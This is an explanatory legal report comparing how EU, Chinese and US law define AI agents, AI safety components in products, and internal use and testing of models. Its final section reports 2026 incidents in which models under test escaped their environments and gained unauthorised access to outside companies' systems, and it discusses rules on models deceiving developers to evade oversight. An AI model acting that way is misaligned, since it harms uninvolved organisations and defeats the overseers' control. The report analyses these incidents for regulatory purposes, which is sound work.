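| Installs security updates on laptops | No | Few or none |
| Finds documents inside a company | No | Few or none |

Only the duties in the first row concern how much an agent may do unsupervised. The others do not require a spending limit, a record of the agent's actions or a person's approval before a payment. Agents are "covered" in the sense that a regulator can ban the worst of them and require some to identify themselves.

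Tool use can also trigger heavier duties because the Commission may consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk. The resulting duties fall on the model's developer, so a firm that gives the agent a company credit card takes on none of these duties.

More recent guidance from the European Commission could bring many more agents into the first row. Under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May, a provider that presents a system as broadly useful must consistently exclude high-risk uses, or the Commission would treat the system as intended for them too. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote such uses. Enzai, an AI governance company, reads the draft as treating a coordinating agent and its sub-agents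 as one high-risk system. On that reading, a firm could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a hiring decision among several programs.

Hacker and Holweg had argued in April for a narrower reading, in which a general purpose alone never makes a system high-risk. Article 25 makes a customer a provider if it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, and they think this rule would be pointless if such systems were already high-risk. The objection has less force against the Commission's draft, because a system is not high-risk under the draft if its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses. Article 25 would then apply to a customer who disregards the exclusion.

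*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the question as unsettled and the draft as "much-needed clarity". The guidelines will not be binding even when final. They also give providers an easy way to avoid the rules, since a firm can repeat a list of forbidden uses in all its documents without changing what its agent can do.

### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, translates the document's definition of agents as "intelligent systems with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

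Before then, Chinese writers had no settled word for an agent. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) found two groups of terms, one built on 代理, meaning "representative", and the other on 智能体, meaning "intelligent entity". The three agencies chose 智能体, which leaves open whether the software represents its user.

The definition joins the five capabilities with "and", so a system presumably needs all of them. People could dispute whether a program has "memory" if it starts every task afresh but keeps track of its steps during the task. "Execution" separates an agent from a chatbot. The definition does not mention tools, a loop or language models, so it would still apply if engineers changed how they build agents.

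The Geopolitechs translation gives the provisions in full. Point 6 deals with who decides, and sorts decisions into three groups:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised it;
- decisions that the agent may make alone.

The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and has the final say over them. The agencies do not assign any specific decision to a group, so it is unclear whether an agent may spend 50 yuan or delete a file without asking.

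Hacker and Holweg propose something similar for European contract law. Users would choose a grade of authority for their agent, and the agent would show it to the other party as a colour and in machine-readable form. The proposal would also list deals that no agent may conclude, such as selling a company's core assets. Their version is easier to enforce because the other party can see the limit before making the deal.

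Point 11 divides agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which applications to allow and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on self-assessment, reporting of information, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

### What legal force the Opinions have

The Opinions have no commencement date and no penalties. Most of their provisions set tasks for officials or encourage industry, with verbs such as "explore", "study" and "improve". Point 5 calls for faster research into policies and regulations on agents, which suggests that the document is not itself the regulation. Filing and recalls are to follow "laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a regulator needs a basis elsewhere to demand them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative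 development of AI agents* (2026), which the central government republished on its website, calls the document "guidelines".

The measures on companion services, which unlike the Opinions are binding, took effect on 15 July 2026. Some commentary mistakenly claims that the Opinions became enforceable on that date, perhaps because the CAC worked on both texts and issued them within a month of each other.

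Later documents on agents are not binding either. In September 2026 the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which focuses more on agents than earlier versions did. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng says the framework is "not mandatory" but regulators may use it as a benchmark. The Internet Society of China's *Requirements of artificial intelligent agent application scenarios based on large scale model* (2025) defines "AI agent", but companies adopt such association standards voluntarily.

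Binding Chinese law reaches agents through the older definitions. DigiChina points out that an agent that recommends or generates content for the public already falls under the rules on those activities. Beijing has also acted against an agent company without relying on any definition of AI. Shortly before the Opinions appeared, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, the maker of a well-known general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

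More law may follow. China Policy notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, included AI legislation in its plan for 2026. In a June essay for the business magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Ji Weidong called for legislation specifically on agents. Ji compares a chatbot to an adviser who only talks, and older software agents to helpers who carry out orders mechanically. Ji considers today's agents different in kind because they choose their own tools and learn by trial and error.

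### The part played by OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own devices. It was popular in China before and after the Opinions. Xinhua illustrated one version of its report on the Opinions with an 11 March photograph of a phone running OpenClaw in Huzhou. Ji's essay includes a 30 May picture of engineers from Tencent's cloud business installing it for free for residents of Hangzhou.

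Neither the Opinions nor the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) mentions OpenClaw. In the Q&A, an official refers to phone assistants, assistants built into other devices, and agents in the cloud, and says that their autonomy and high permissions have brought privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. An open-source agent with access to somebody's files and accounts presents all of these risks, so OpenClaw's popularity probably added urgency, though the evidence for this is circumstantial.

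The Opinions also carry out a State Council policy from August 2025, which set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027. Of their 38 points, 19 set out uses for agents in fields from farming to the courts. The Opinions encourage Chinese developers to contribute to open-source agent projects, so the authorities evidently did not regard software like OpenClaw mainly as something to suppress.

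### "Electronic agents" in the United States

None of the main state AI laws discussed so far makes coverage depend on whether a system is an agent. Osmond and Jego report that the 2023 AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, has no separate definition of agentic AI. The institute has since begun work specifically on agents.

The word "agent" does appear in US federal law. One of the five alternatives in the 2018 defence act's definition of AI covers systems designed to act rationally, including "an intelligent software agent or embodied robot". Congress did not explain what a software agent is.

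The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 does define an "electronic agent". It is a computer program or other automated means used "independently to initiate an action" or respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing the action at the time. A contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Every state except New York has adopted a uniform act with almost the same definition.

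Congress was thinking of automated ordering systems, but the wording fits a 2026 agent well because it depends on the absence of human review, not on any technology. It works partly because it has a narrow purpose, which is to help a court decide whether a deal is valid. It does not require anyone to make the agent safe.

A script that pays the rent on the first of each month shows how much these definitions differ.

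| Definition | Smart thermostat | Rent-paying script | One language model with email and payment tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Inside | Arguable | Inside |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, "agentic AI" | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Osmond and Jego's proposal | Outside | Outside | Inside, if it keeps to its instructions |
| China's Opinions | Probably outside | Outside | Inside |
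| E-SIGN Act, "electronic agent" | Outside, unless it buys something | Inside | Inside |

Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Penn State, compared thirteen texts on agentic AI from governments and international bodies. According to his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), their shared vocabulary of "autonomy" and "oversight" hides sharp differences in what the texts do.

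### One laptop in three places

A retired teacher installs an open-source agent on a laptop and connects it to the 3-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, whose developer has published the parameters for download. The teacher gives the agent access to an email account and a payment card and asks it to organise a family reunion. The agent writes to hotels and relatives, picks the wrong weekend and pays two non-refundable deposits.

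In the Lyon case, the setup is an AI system because the model learned from data. The teacher is not a deployer because Article 3(4), as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes it, excludes anyone using a system in "a personal non-professional activity". *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) says more broadly that the Act exempts private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes.

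The personal-use exemption, however, covers only deployers. Providers include anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that "putting into service" includes supply "for own use in the Union". The teacher, who joined a model to a program and used the result, could therefore seem to be a provider. The teacher probably isn't one, because a provider must act "under its own name or trademark" and people rarely name a setup on a private laptop.

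The volunteers who wrote the agent can be providers even though they charge nothing. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 50. An agent that writes emails generates text, so Article 50 would require the volunteers to mark that text in a form that software can detect. If they state on their website that the agent can do anything, it would also be high-risk under the Commission's draft, and they would lose the exemption completely from December 2027.

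The volunteers have a good answer to all this if their download contains no model. Code without a model cannot infer anything, so it is arguably not an AI system until somebody connects a model. On that view, the system first existed on the teacher's laptop and may have no provider.

The rules on general-purpose models do not cover the model's developer, because the model falls below the Commission's indicative compute threshold. The hotels have no right to be told that a machine wrote to them. Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 50 requires direct interaction with the system, and that merely receiving an agent's email does not qualify. This is convincing for one booking request, but less so if the hotel asks several follow-up questions and the agent answers each within seconds.

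The AI Act has no rule about the lost deposits. Whether they can be recovered depends on national contract law, and the rules on mistakes differ between member states. Hacker and Holweg expect the person who used the agent to bear the loss.

**Chengdu.** The agent has all five capabilities in the Opinions, but the Opinions place no duties on the teacher or the volunteers. The generative AI measures do not apply because the teacher only uses the software privately, and the deep synthesis provisions do not cover a model running on a laptop. The volunteers publish code but run no service, so they fall outside these rules. The model's developer probably does too, unless it also offers the model to the public online.

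**Sacramento.** The model is far too small for SB 53, the AI Transparency Act does not require labels on text, and nobody is using the agent to make a consequential decision about another person. The relevant laws are the E-SIGN Act and California's version of the uniform act. The agent is an "electronic agent" under both, and the teacher, who set it to work and gave it the card, will probably have to honour the bookings.

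| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Outside: personal use, and no name on the system | Outside: offers no service to the public | No AI duties; probably bound by the bookings |
| The volunteers | Arguable: open-source exemption, unless Article 50 or the high-risk rules apply | Probably outside: run no service | Outside |
| The model's developer | Outside: below the compute threshold | Probably outside: published a file, not a service | Outside: below the compute threshold |

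Small changes to the facts change who has legal duties. If the teacher connects the same agent to a large commercial model over the internet, the company behind that model has duties in the EU and China, and in California if the model is big enough. The agent still has the same card and the same permission to use it. If the teacher opens a tutoring business and has the agent rank job applicants, Article 25 will make the teacher the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027. The teacher would then need to document training data that only the model's developer has seen.

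A phone maker that installs the agent on every handset under its own brand would be a provider in the EU, and also in China if the agent generates content for the phones' owners. In China it would have to complete a filing if its service could influence public opinion, and officials have tended to read that condition broadly. In California the contracts the agents made would still be valid, and the phone maker would have no duty under SB 53 unless it had also trained a frontier model.

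## "Safety component": AI built into products

Governments regulated cars, lifts and medical devices long before anyone built AI into them. A legislature writing an AI law can add duties to the older rules or leave AI to the regulators who already inspect the product. The EU has done some of each. The United States has left AI in products to agencies that use their own terms, and most of those terms do not mention AI.

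### Two conditions and two lists

The AI Act has two routes to high-risk status. One is the list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The other, in Article 6(1), is for products, and an AI system has to meet both of these conditions:

- it is intended as a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover, or it is itself such a product;
- the law in question requires a third party to assess the product before sale.

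The third party is usually a "notified body", a testing organisation that a member state has authorised. Software that looks for tumours in scans is itself a product, because EU medical device law covers diagnostic software, while a program that controls a lift's doors is a component.

Annex I of the Act lists the product laws in two sections. Section A covers lifts, toys, medical devices, radio equipment and gas appliances, among others, and the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in these products. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in those products from nearly all of the Act, so a carmaker whose AI is classed as high-risk has almost no duties under the Act itself. The provisions that still apply mainly require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it next writes rules for the sector.

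### Purpose or consequence

Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that "fulfils a safety function" for a product or AI system, or one whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

The first half of the definition depends on the provider's declared intended purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give the example of a camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near. The second half depends on what happens if the system goes wrong, whatever its maker intended. Software that times a lift's doors may exist only to move people faster, but a fault could injure someone.

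Two home heating programs show the difference. One adjusts the burner in a gas boiler to save fuel. It is a safety component if the boiler's design means that a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The other learns when a household is at home and schedules the heating. It is not a safety component, because at worst it can leave people cold or raise their bills. The Commission counts wrong outputs as failures and serious psychological harm as harm to health. It excludes purely financial loss and dangers that are only theoretical.

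### What the Omnibus did to the definition

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 kept both halves of the definition of "safety component." Its final text clarifies the first half by requiring that the provider intended the component to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. In its draft, the Commission had already interpreted the old wording that way.

The Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6, which apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Under paragraph 1a, systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of convenience, efficiency, user assistance and the like are not safety components. But any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one under paragraph 1b. Together they change little, since the lift doors and the gas boiler are still covered. They may leave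 a gap for property, which the definition protects but paragraph 1b does not mention. An efficiency program whose failure could wreck an industrial boiler in an empty building might no longer count as a safety component.

Paragraph 1c probably removes more products from the high-risk category. Under it, outside assessments don't count if a product needs them only because of risks other than safety, such as interference with radio signals. EU law on radio equipment, which covers almost anything with Wi-Fi, lets manufacturers check ordinary safety themselves but can require an outside body to assess the radio side. For example, a Wi-Fi smoke alarm that uses AI to tell burnt toast from a fire is meant to prevent harm, and before the change its radio could have made it high-risk. Now it probably isn't high-risk, unless another law in Annex I requires an outside assessment of its safety.

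Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows official technical standards. The Commission's draft still treats such products as meeting the condition of outside assessment, so a product can be high-risk and be sold without one. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) describes this as a broad reading that catches more systems than businesses may have expected. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers can still skip the notified body, provided they also follow standards covering the AI Act's requirements.

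The Omnibus adds a list of codes to an annex of the Act, showing which technologies each notified body is competent to assess. One code covers "other emerging AI technologies", including "Agentic AI". The Act therefore now mentions agentic AI but does not define it.

### A brake, a voice and a teddy bear

Consider an AI system in a car that monitors the road and brakes when a collision is imminent. It meets the first half of the definition because its purpose is to prevent harm, and the second because cars need official approval before sale. The system is therefore high-risk, but cars are in Section B, so vehicle regulators oversee its maker under vehicle rules. A lift maker that uses similar technology to detect a hand between closing doors will have to meet the full set of AI Act duties.

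Suppose a car's voice assistant can play music, change the cruising speed or make the car follow the one ahead more closely. The assistant exists for convenience, so it does not meet the first half of the definition. But if it mishears the driver and shortens the gap on a motorway, its failure endangers people, which meets the second half. The Commission treats lane assistance the same way, even where the provider offers it as a comfort feature.

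The answer could change with how the car is engineered. If the assistant only passes requests to a separate controller, which refuses any unsafe gap or speed, a misheard word is an annoyance rather than a danger. The carmaker would then have a good argument that the controller is a safety component but the assistant is not. An assistant that correctly carries out a driver's unwise request has also not malfunctioned.

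Article 2(2) lists the few provisions of the AI Act that still apply to a high-risk assistant and, read literally, leaves out the chatbot disclosure duty in Article 50. An assistant that is not high-risk still has to meet that duty. Oddly, the more dangerous assistant therefore has fewer duties under the Act, and vehicle law has to make up the difference.

The Commission gives a music recommender in a connected toy as its example of a harmless system. A toy that holds conversations is harder to classify. Testers from PIRG, an American consumer group, reported in November 2025 that Kumma, a talking teddy bear built on an OpenAI model, had told them where in a house to find knives and matches.

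An answer unfit for a child is better seen as a failure in a product made for children, though the maker could argue that the answer is accurate and the chatbot is working normally. The Commission's list of failures, which includes incorrect outputs and misclassification, is loose enough to allow this view. On the broad reading described above, the toy must also belong to a category for which toy law requires outside assessment. If it does, the chatbot is high-risk and the full duties apply, because toys are in Section A.

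| System | Safety component? | Section of Annex I | Main result under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking in a car | Yes, by purpose | B | Left to vehicle rules |
| Door control in a lift | Yes, by consequence | A | Full high-risk duties |
| Car assistant that can shorten the following distance | Probably, by consequence | B | Left to vehicle rules |
| Car assistant for music only | No | Not relevant | Must not pass for a person |
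| Chatbot in a toy | Arguable, by consequence | A | Full duties, if toy law requires outside assessment |

### Machinery changes lists

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B so that makers of industrial machines would not have to follow two overlapping laws. Ståhl and Romani (2026), both officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object on behalf of the people who work with the machines in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a warehouse forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and never engages. No record exists to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

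Record-keeping is one of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which amend the technical parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani call the wait a two-year limbo.

That is somewhat unfair, because the duties for AI in lifts and toys start on the same day. The Commission also has firmer obligations for machinery than for cars. When it writes vehicle rules, it only has to take the AI Act into account, but for machinery it has a deadline and must ensure a consistent level of protection. The main weakness is that this depends on the Commission finishing on time. If it is late, lift makers will have AI duties that forklift makers do not. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime,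 but as Ståhl and Romani point out, standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee.

They also fear that further narrowing of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. Braking seems the least likely of the examples to be excluded, since its stated purpose is to prevent injury. The Machinery Regulation's wording is a bigger problem. It requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A detector that learned to recognise people in the factory and has not changed since arguably does not evolve, though it is still plainly AI under the AI Act's basic definition. If a machine needs outside assessment only because of that phrase, its maker could argue that the detector is not high-risk.

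### The new dates

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. It also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where duties can be reduced because a law in Section A already gives equal protection. A medical device company could therefore have fewer AI Act duties even if the definitions stay the same.

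Systems already on sale keep their exemption, and the Omnibus clarifies that the exemption covers a type and model, not just the units sold before the cut-off. If a lift company sells the first unit of a new model in June 2028, it can still sell identical units in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor whose model appears in September 2028 must meet them from the start. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

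### When an update makes a new system

The exemption is hard to apply because companies use software to change products after selling them. Tesla put the chatbot Grok into its cars through a software update in July 2025. At first Grok could talk to the driver but not operate the car. The Commission's draft confirms that AI supplied as an update, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk, just like AI built in from the beginning.

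Under the Act, a system loses the exemption after "significant changes" in its design. A high-risk system that has already passed its assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A recital treats the two terms as equivalent in substance.

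A program sold to hospitals to mark suspected fractures on X-rays can be used to test the definition. The medical device rules require an outside assessment of the program.

- In one update, the company retrains the program on more images, within limits it set out in the original assessment. This is not a substantial modification, and the Act says so expressly for systems that keep learning.
- In another, it adds a generative model that writes the radiologist's report. Nobody assessed the program for that, and its purpose has changed from pointing at a bone to stating findings. The company needs a new assessment, and an older program loses its exemption.

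A program that only stores and displays patient records by fixed rules is not an AI system. If an update adds a generative summary of each patient's history, the company supplies an AI system for the first time on the date of the update, and it cannot rely on the age of the records program. Whether the summary is high-risk depends on its purpose. It is probably a medical device if the company offers it to help doctors diagnose, but probably not if it only helps clerks find an address, though the duty to mark generated text may still apply. Generative systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that duty.

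If a company other than the original maker, such as a maintenance firm, substantially modifies the AI in a lift, it becomes the AI's provider under Article 25 and takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. The Omnibus requires the first provider to help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known faults and giving access for testing. The first provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

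Updates to cars follow vehicle law instead. A United Nations regulation that the EU applies requires carmakers to check whether each update affects the car's approval.

A series of small updates is the hardest case. Each may be too minor to count, but after twenty of them the program may do things that nobody assessed at the start. The definition refers to "a change", so a company could judge each update separately. An inspector would have to compare the current program with the version that passed, which is possible only if the company has kept good records.

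### The FDA: can the doctor check the reasoning?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI under a definition of "device" that predates it by decades. A device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", to treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. Software qualifies based on its intended purpose, whether or not it infers.

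In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. The exclusion has four conditions:

- the software does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines;
- it supports a health professional, not a patient;
- the professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

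The program that marks fractures fails the first condition, so it is a device. A chatbot sold to patients for diagnosing their own symptoms fails the third condition.

With the fourth condition, Congress made readability a legal test for medical programs. Suppose two programs recommend antibiotics from the same patient records with the same accuracy. One is a regression that shows how much each fact contributed, so the doctor can check it. The other is a neural network that gives only an answer, so the FDA regulates it.

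Generative AI makes the test harder to apply. A language model can accompany its recommendation with a fluent explanation and links to guidelines, which look like a basis a doctor can review, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A doctor who checks the cited guidelines can still judge the recommendation on its merits, which is arguably all the statute requires, but a hurried doctor may not check them. The FDA relaxed its reading in January 2026, when it said it would generally not enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Its 2022 guidance had expected a list of options.

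The FDA handles updates much as the EU does. A manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but since the end of 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a plan for changes in advance.

### Road safety: who is driving?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the engineering association SAE International's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. At Level 4 and above, the system does not need a human to take over within its limits. The levels describe how the car and driver share the work, so a Level 2 system can be technically more capable than a Level 3 one.

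NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, and the agency can investigate defects and seek a recall. Under its reporting rules, the crashes a company must report depend on the car's level of driving automation.

Autopilot's status as a Level 2 system shaped NHTSA's investigation of it. The agency opened the investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or a similar feature hit vehicles at emergency scenes. At Level 4, failing to see a parked fire engine would itself have been the obvious defect. At Level 2, Tesla could say that the driver was responsible for seeing it, so NHTSA had to ask whether the car did enough to keep drivers watching. It concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

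In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. According to the recall notice, the defect was that the cars' controls might not prevent drivers from misusing a Level 2 feature. Tesla issued a software update that added more warnings, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that was enough.

Like "intended purpose" in the EU, the automation level gives the manufacturer considerable control, because it depends on the role the design gives the driver. A company can improve its system for years and still call it Level 2 as long as it tells drivers to supervise. That strategy has limits, since in the Autopilot case the agency could hold Tesla to the consequences of its own classification, but it did so only after people had died. The EU's failure-based test covers the same danger before sale, although for cars responsibility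 then passes to vehicle regulators.

### China: product or service

In China, whether AI is in software or in a machine affects who pays after an accident. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil disputes about AI. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*, reports that the guidance applies existing laws, including the Civil Code, to deepfakes, cloned voices and false statements by AI. The guidance reportedly treats software differently from embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot.

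The difference matters because the Civil Code makes a producer liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault, while victims of other harms usually have to prove fault. In a case that became public in January 2026, a chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised compensation if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the chatbot was a service and not a product, so the user had to show that the company was at fault, and the claim failed.

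On that reasoning, a car owner whose AI brakes fail can rely on the stricter rule, because the brakes are part of a car, but someone who follows bad advice from a phone chatbot cannot. It is less clear how the rule applies to the talking bear. If it tells a child how to light a match, the parents will say that they bought a defective toy, and the maker will say that the harm came from words generated by an online service.

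The EU has removed much of that argument. Its revised product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so the parents would not have to show that the defect was in the bear rather than in the program.

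## "To the public" and "on the market": internal use and testing

A company can train a model and keep it for its own use. Such a model may meet the definitions of an AI system, a general-purpose model and a frontier model and still be out of a regulator's reach, because most AI laws apply only once a company offers the system to others. California's SB 53 is a partial exception, since it requires the largest developers to deal with the risks of models that only their own staff use.

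### The wording of the conditions

| Law | What brings a company in | What keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures, Article 2 | Using the technology "to provide services to the public" in mainland China | Organisations that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without serving the mainland public |
| EU AI Act, Article 2 | "Placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", or placing general-purpose models on the market | Research, testing and development before release; systems and models for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" |
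| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model. Large developers must also manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use of" their models | No exemption for research |

In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a Han Kun commentary, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) saw two benefits in China's exclusion, which was not in the April draft. It greatly reduces the burden on developers while they are building a model, and it lets ordinary companies use generative AI to speed up their own work without worrying about the measures.

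In AGORA's translation, Article 22 defines "provider" and "user" but not "the public". The rules don't cover a bank that gives a chatbot only to its staff. A developer that sells access to three hospitals could argue that three chosen customers are not the public, though the argument is weaker if patients read the system's answers.

The exclusion ends at launch, and some duties then apply to work done earlier. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced data for pre-training, and a company that ignored this while exempt cannot fix it on launch day. Before launch, the CAC cannot use the measures to ask about the data, because the Article 19 duty to explain training data to inspectors applies only to providers.

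The EU has two triggers, placing on the market and putting into service. Placing on the market means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time, paid or free, "in the course of a commercial activity". Putting into service covers supply for first use by a deployer and supply "for own use in the Union". Article 2 applies the own-use trigger only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models. An insurer in Lyon that builds a program to rank job applicants is therefore a provider even if it never sells the program, but on a plain reading, a developer that never places its general-purpose model on the market is not.

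The definition of a general-purpose model also has an exception for research and prototyping. In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, the legal commentator Zhang Ying (2026) argues that this exception now looks fatal to the Act's control of frontier laboratories. Zhang thinks the drafters imagined a finished, static product and did not see that a model still in development can do most of what the finished one will.

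SB 53 avoids the problem because its duties begin with training, not release. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally will evade human oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and normally sends the state's emergency services office a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months. But the public report on each new model is due only when the developer makes the model available to a third party. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that explicitly covers development and requires annual outside audits, but Zhang notes that its main disclosures are also not due until deployment.

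### Tests that reached real companies

Several laboratories reported in 2026 that models had left their tests and reached other organisations' systems.

- In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public registry of software. Independent researchers, who revealed this in September, said that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that they had done harmless tasks and gathered public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.
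- In July came the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.
- An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.
- On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, treating them as part of the exercise.

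A test is not a service to the public, so China's generative AI measures would not cover a Chinese laboratory in the same position, but other laws would. Zhang points out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed several crimes.

SB 53 covers the developers if their models were above its compute threshold, but it may not have required them to report anything. Under the act, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no account of these incidents mentions either. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape from a hacking test might qualify, but a company could reasonably argue that it did not.

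### The AI Office before release

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) matches these powers to Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

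Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient. One topic in the Office's requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which is largely a question about testing.

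Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It is unclear whether Article 92 allows this, because it covers evaluations of general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of that term excludes models in development.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until retirement. PPC Land reported that the Commission's 2025 guidelines use the same starting point. The duty to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk supports this reading because it can fall due before training ends.

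The lifecycle argument shows that once a developer brings a model to market, its duties cover how it trained and tested that model, but it does not show that the Act covers a model that never reaches the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research, warns against confusing these two questions.

The guidelines may let the Office reach some models used only internally. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original developer builds from one large pre-training run, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Zhang observes that laboratories mostly improve an existing frontier model and seldom train one from scratch. The Office could treat OpenAI's internal research model as another version of a released model if it came from the same run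 as a product on sale in the EU, but would need a different argument if it came from a new run. The exemption would not help a company that tested a model already on sale.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori describes the AI Act as product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market", which fit badly when an unreleased model has acted on real systems.

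The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A model inside another company's servers is in the real world, but nobody planned these escapes as trials. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. The best version of this argument is that the exemption protects testing,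 and that what a model does beyond the test environment is no longer testing. Even then, the Office would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the market or put a system into service.

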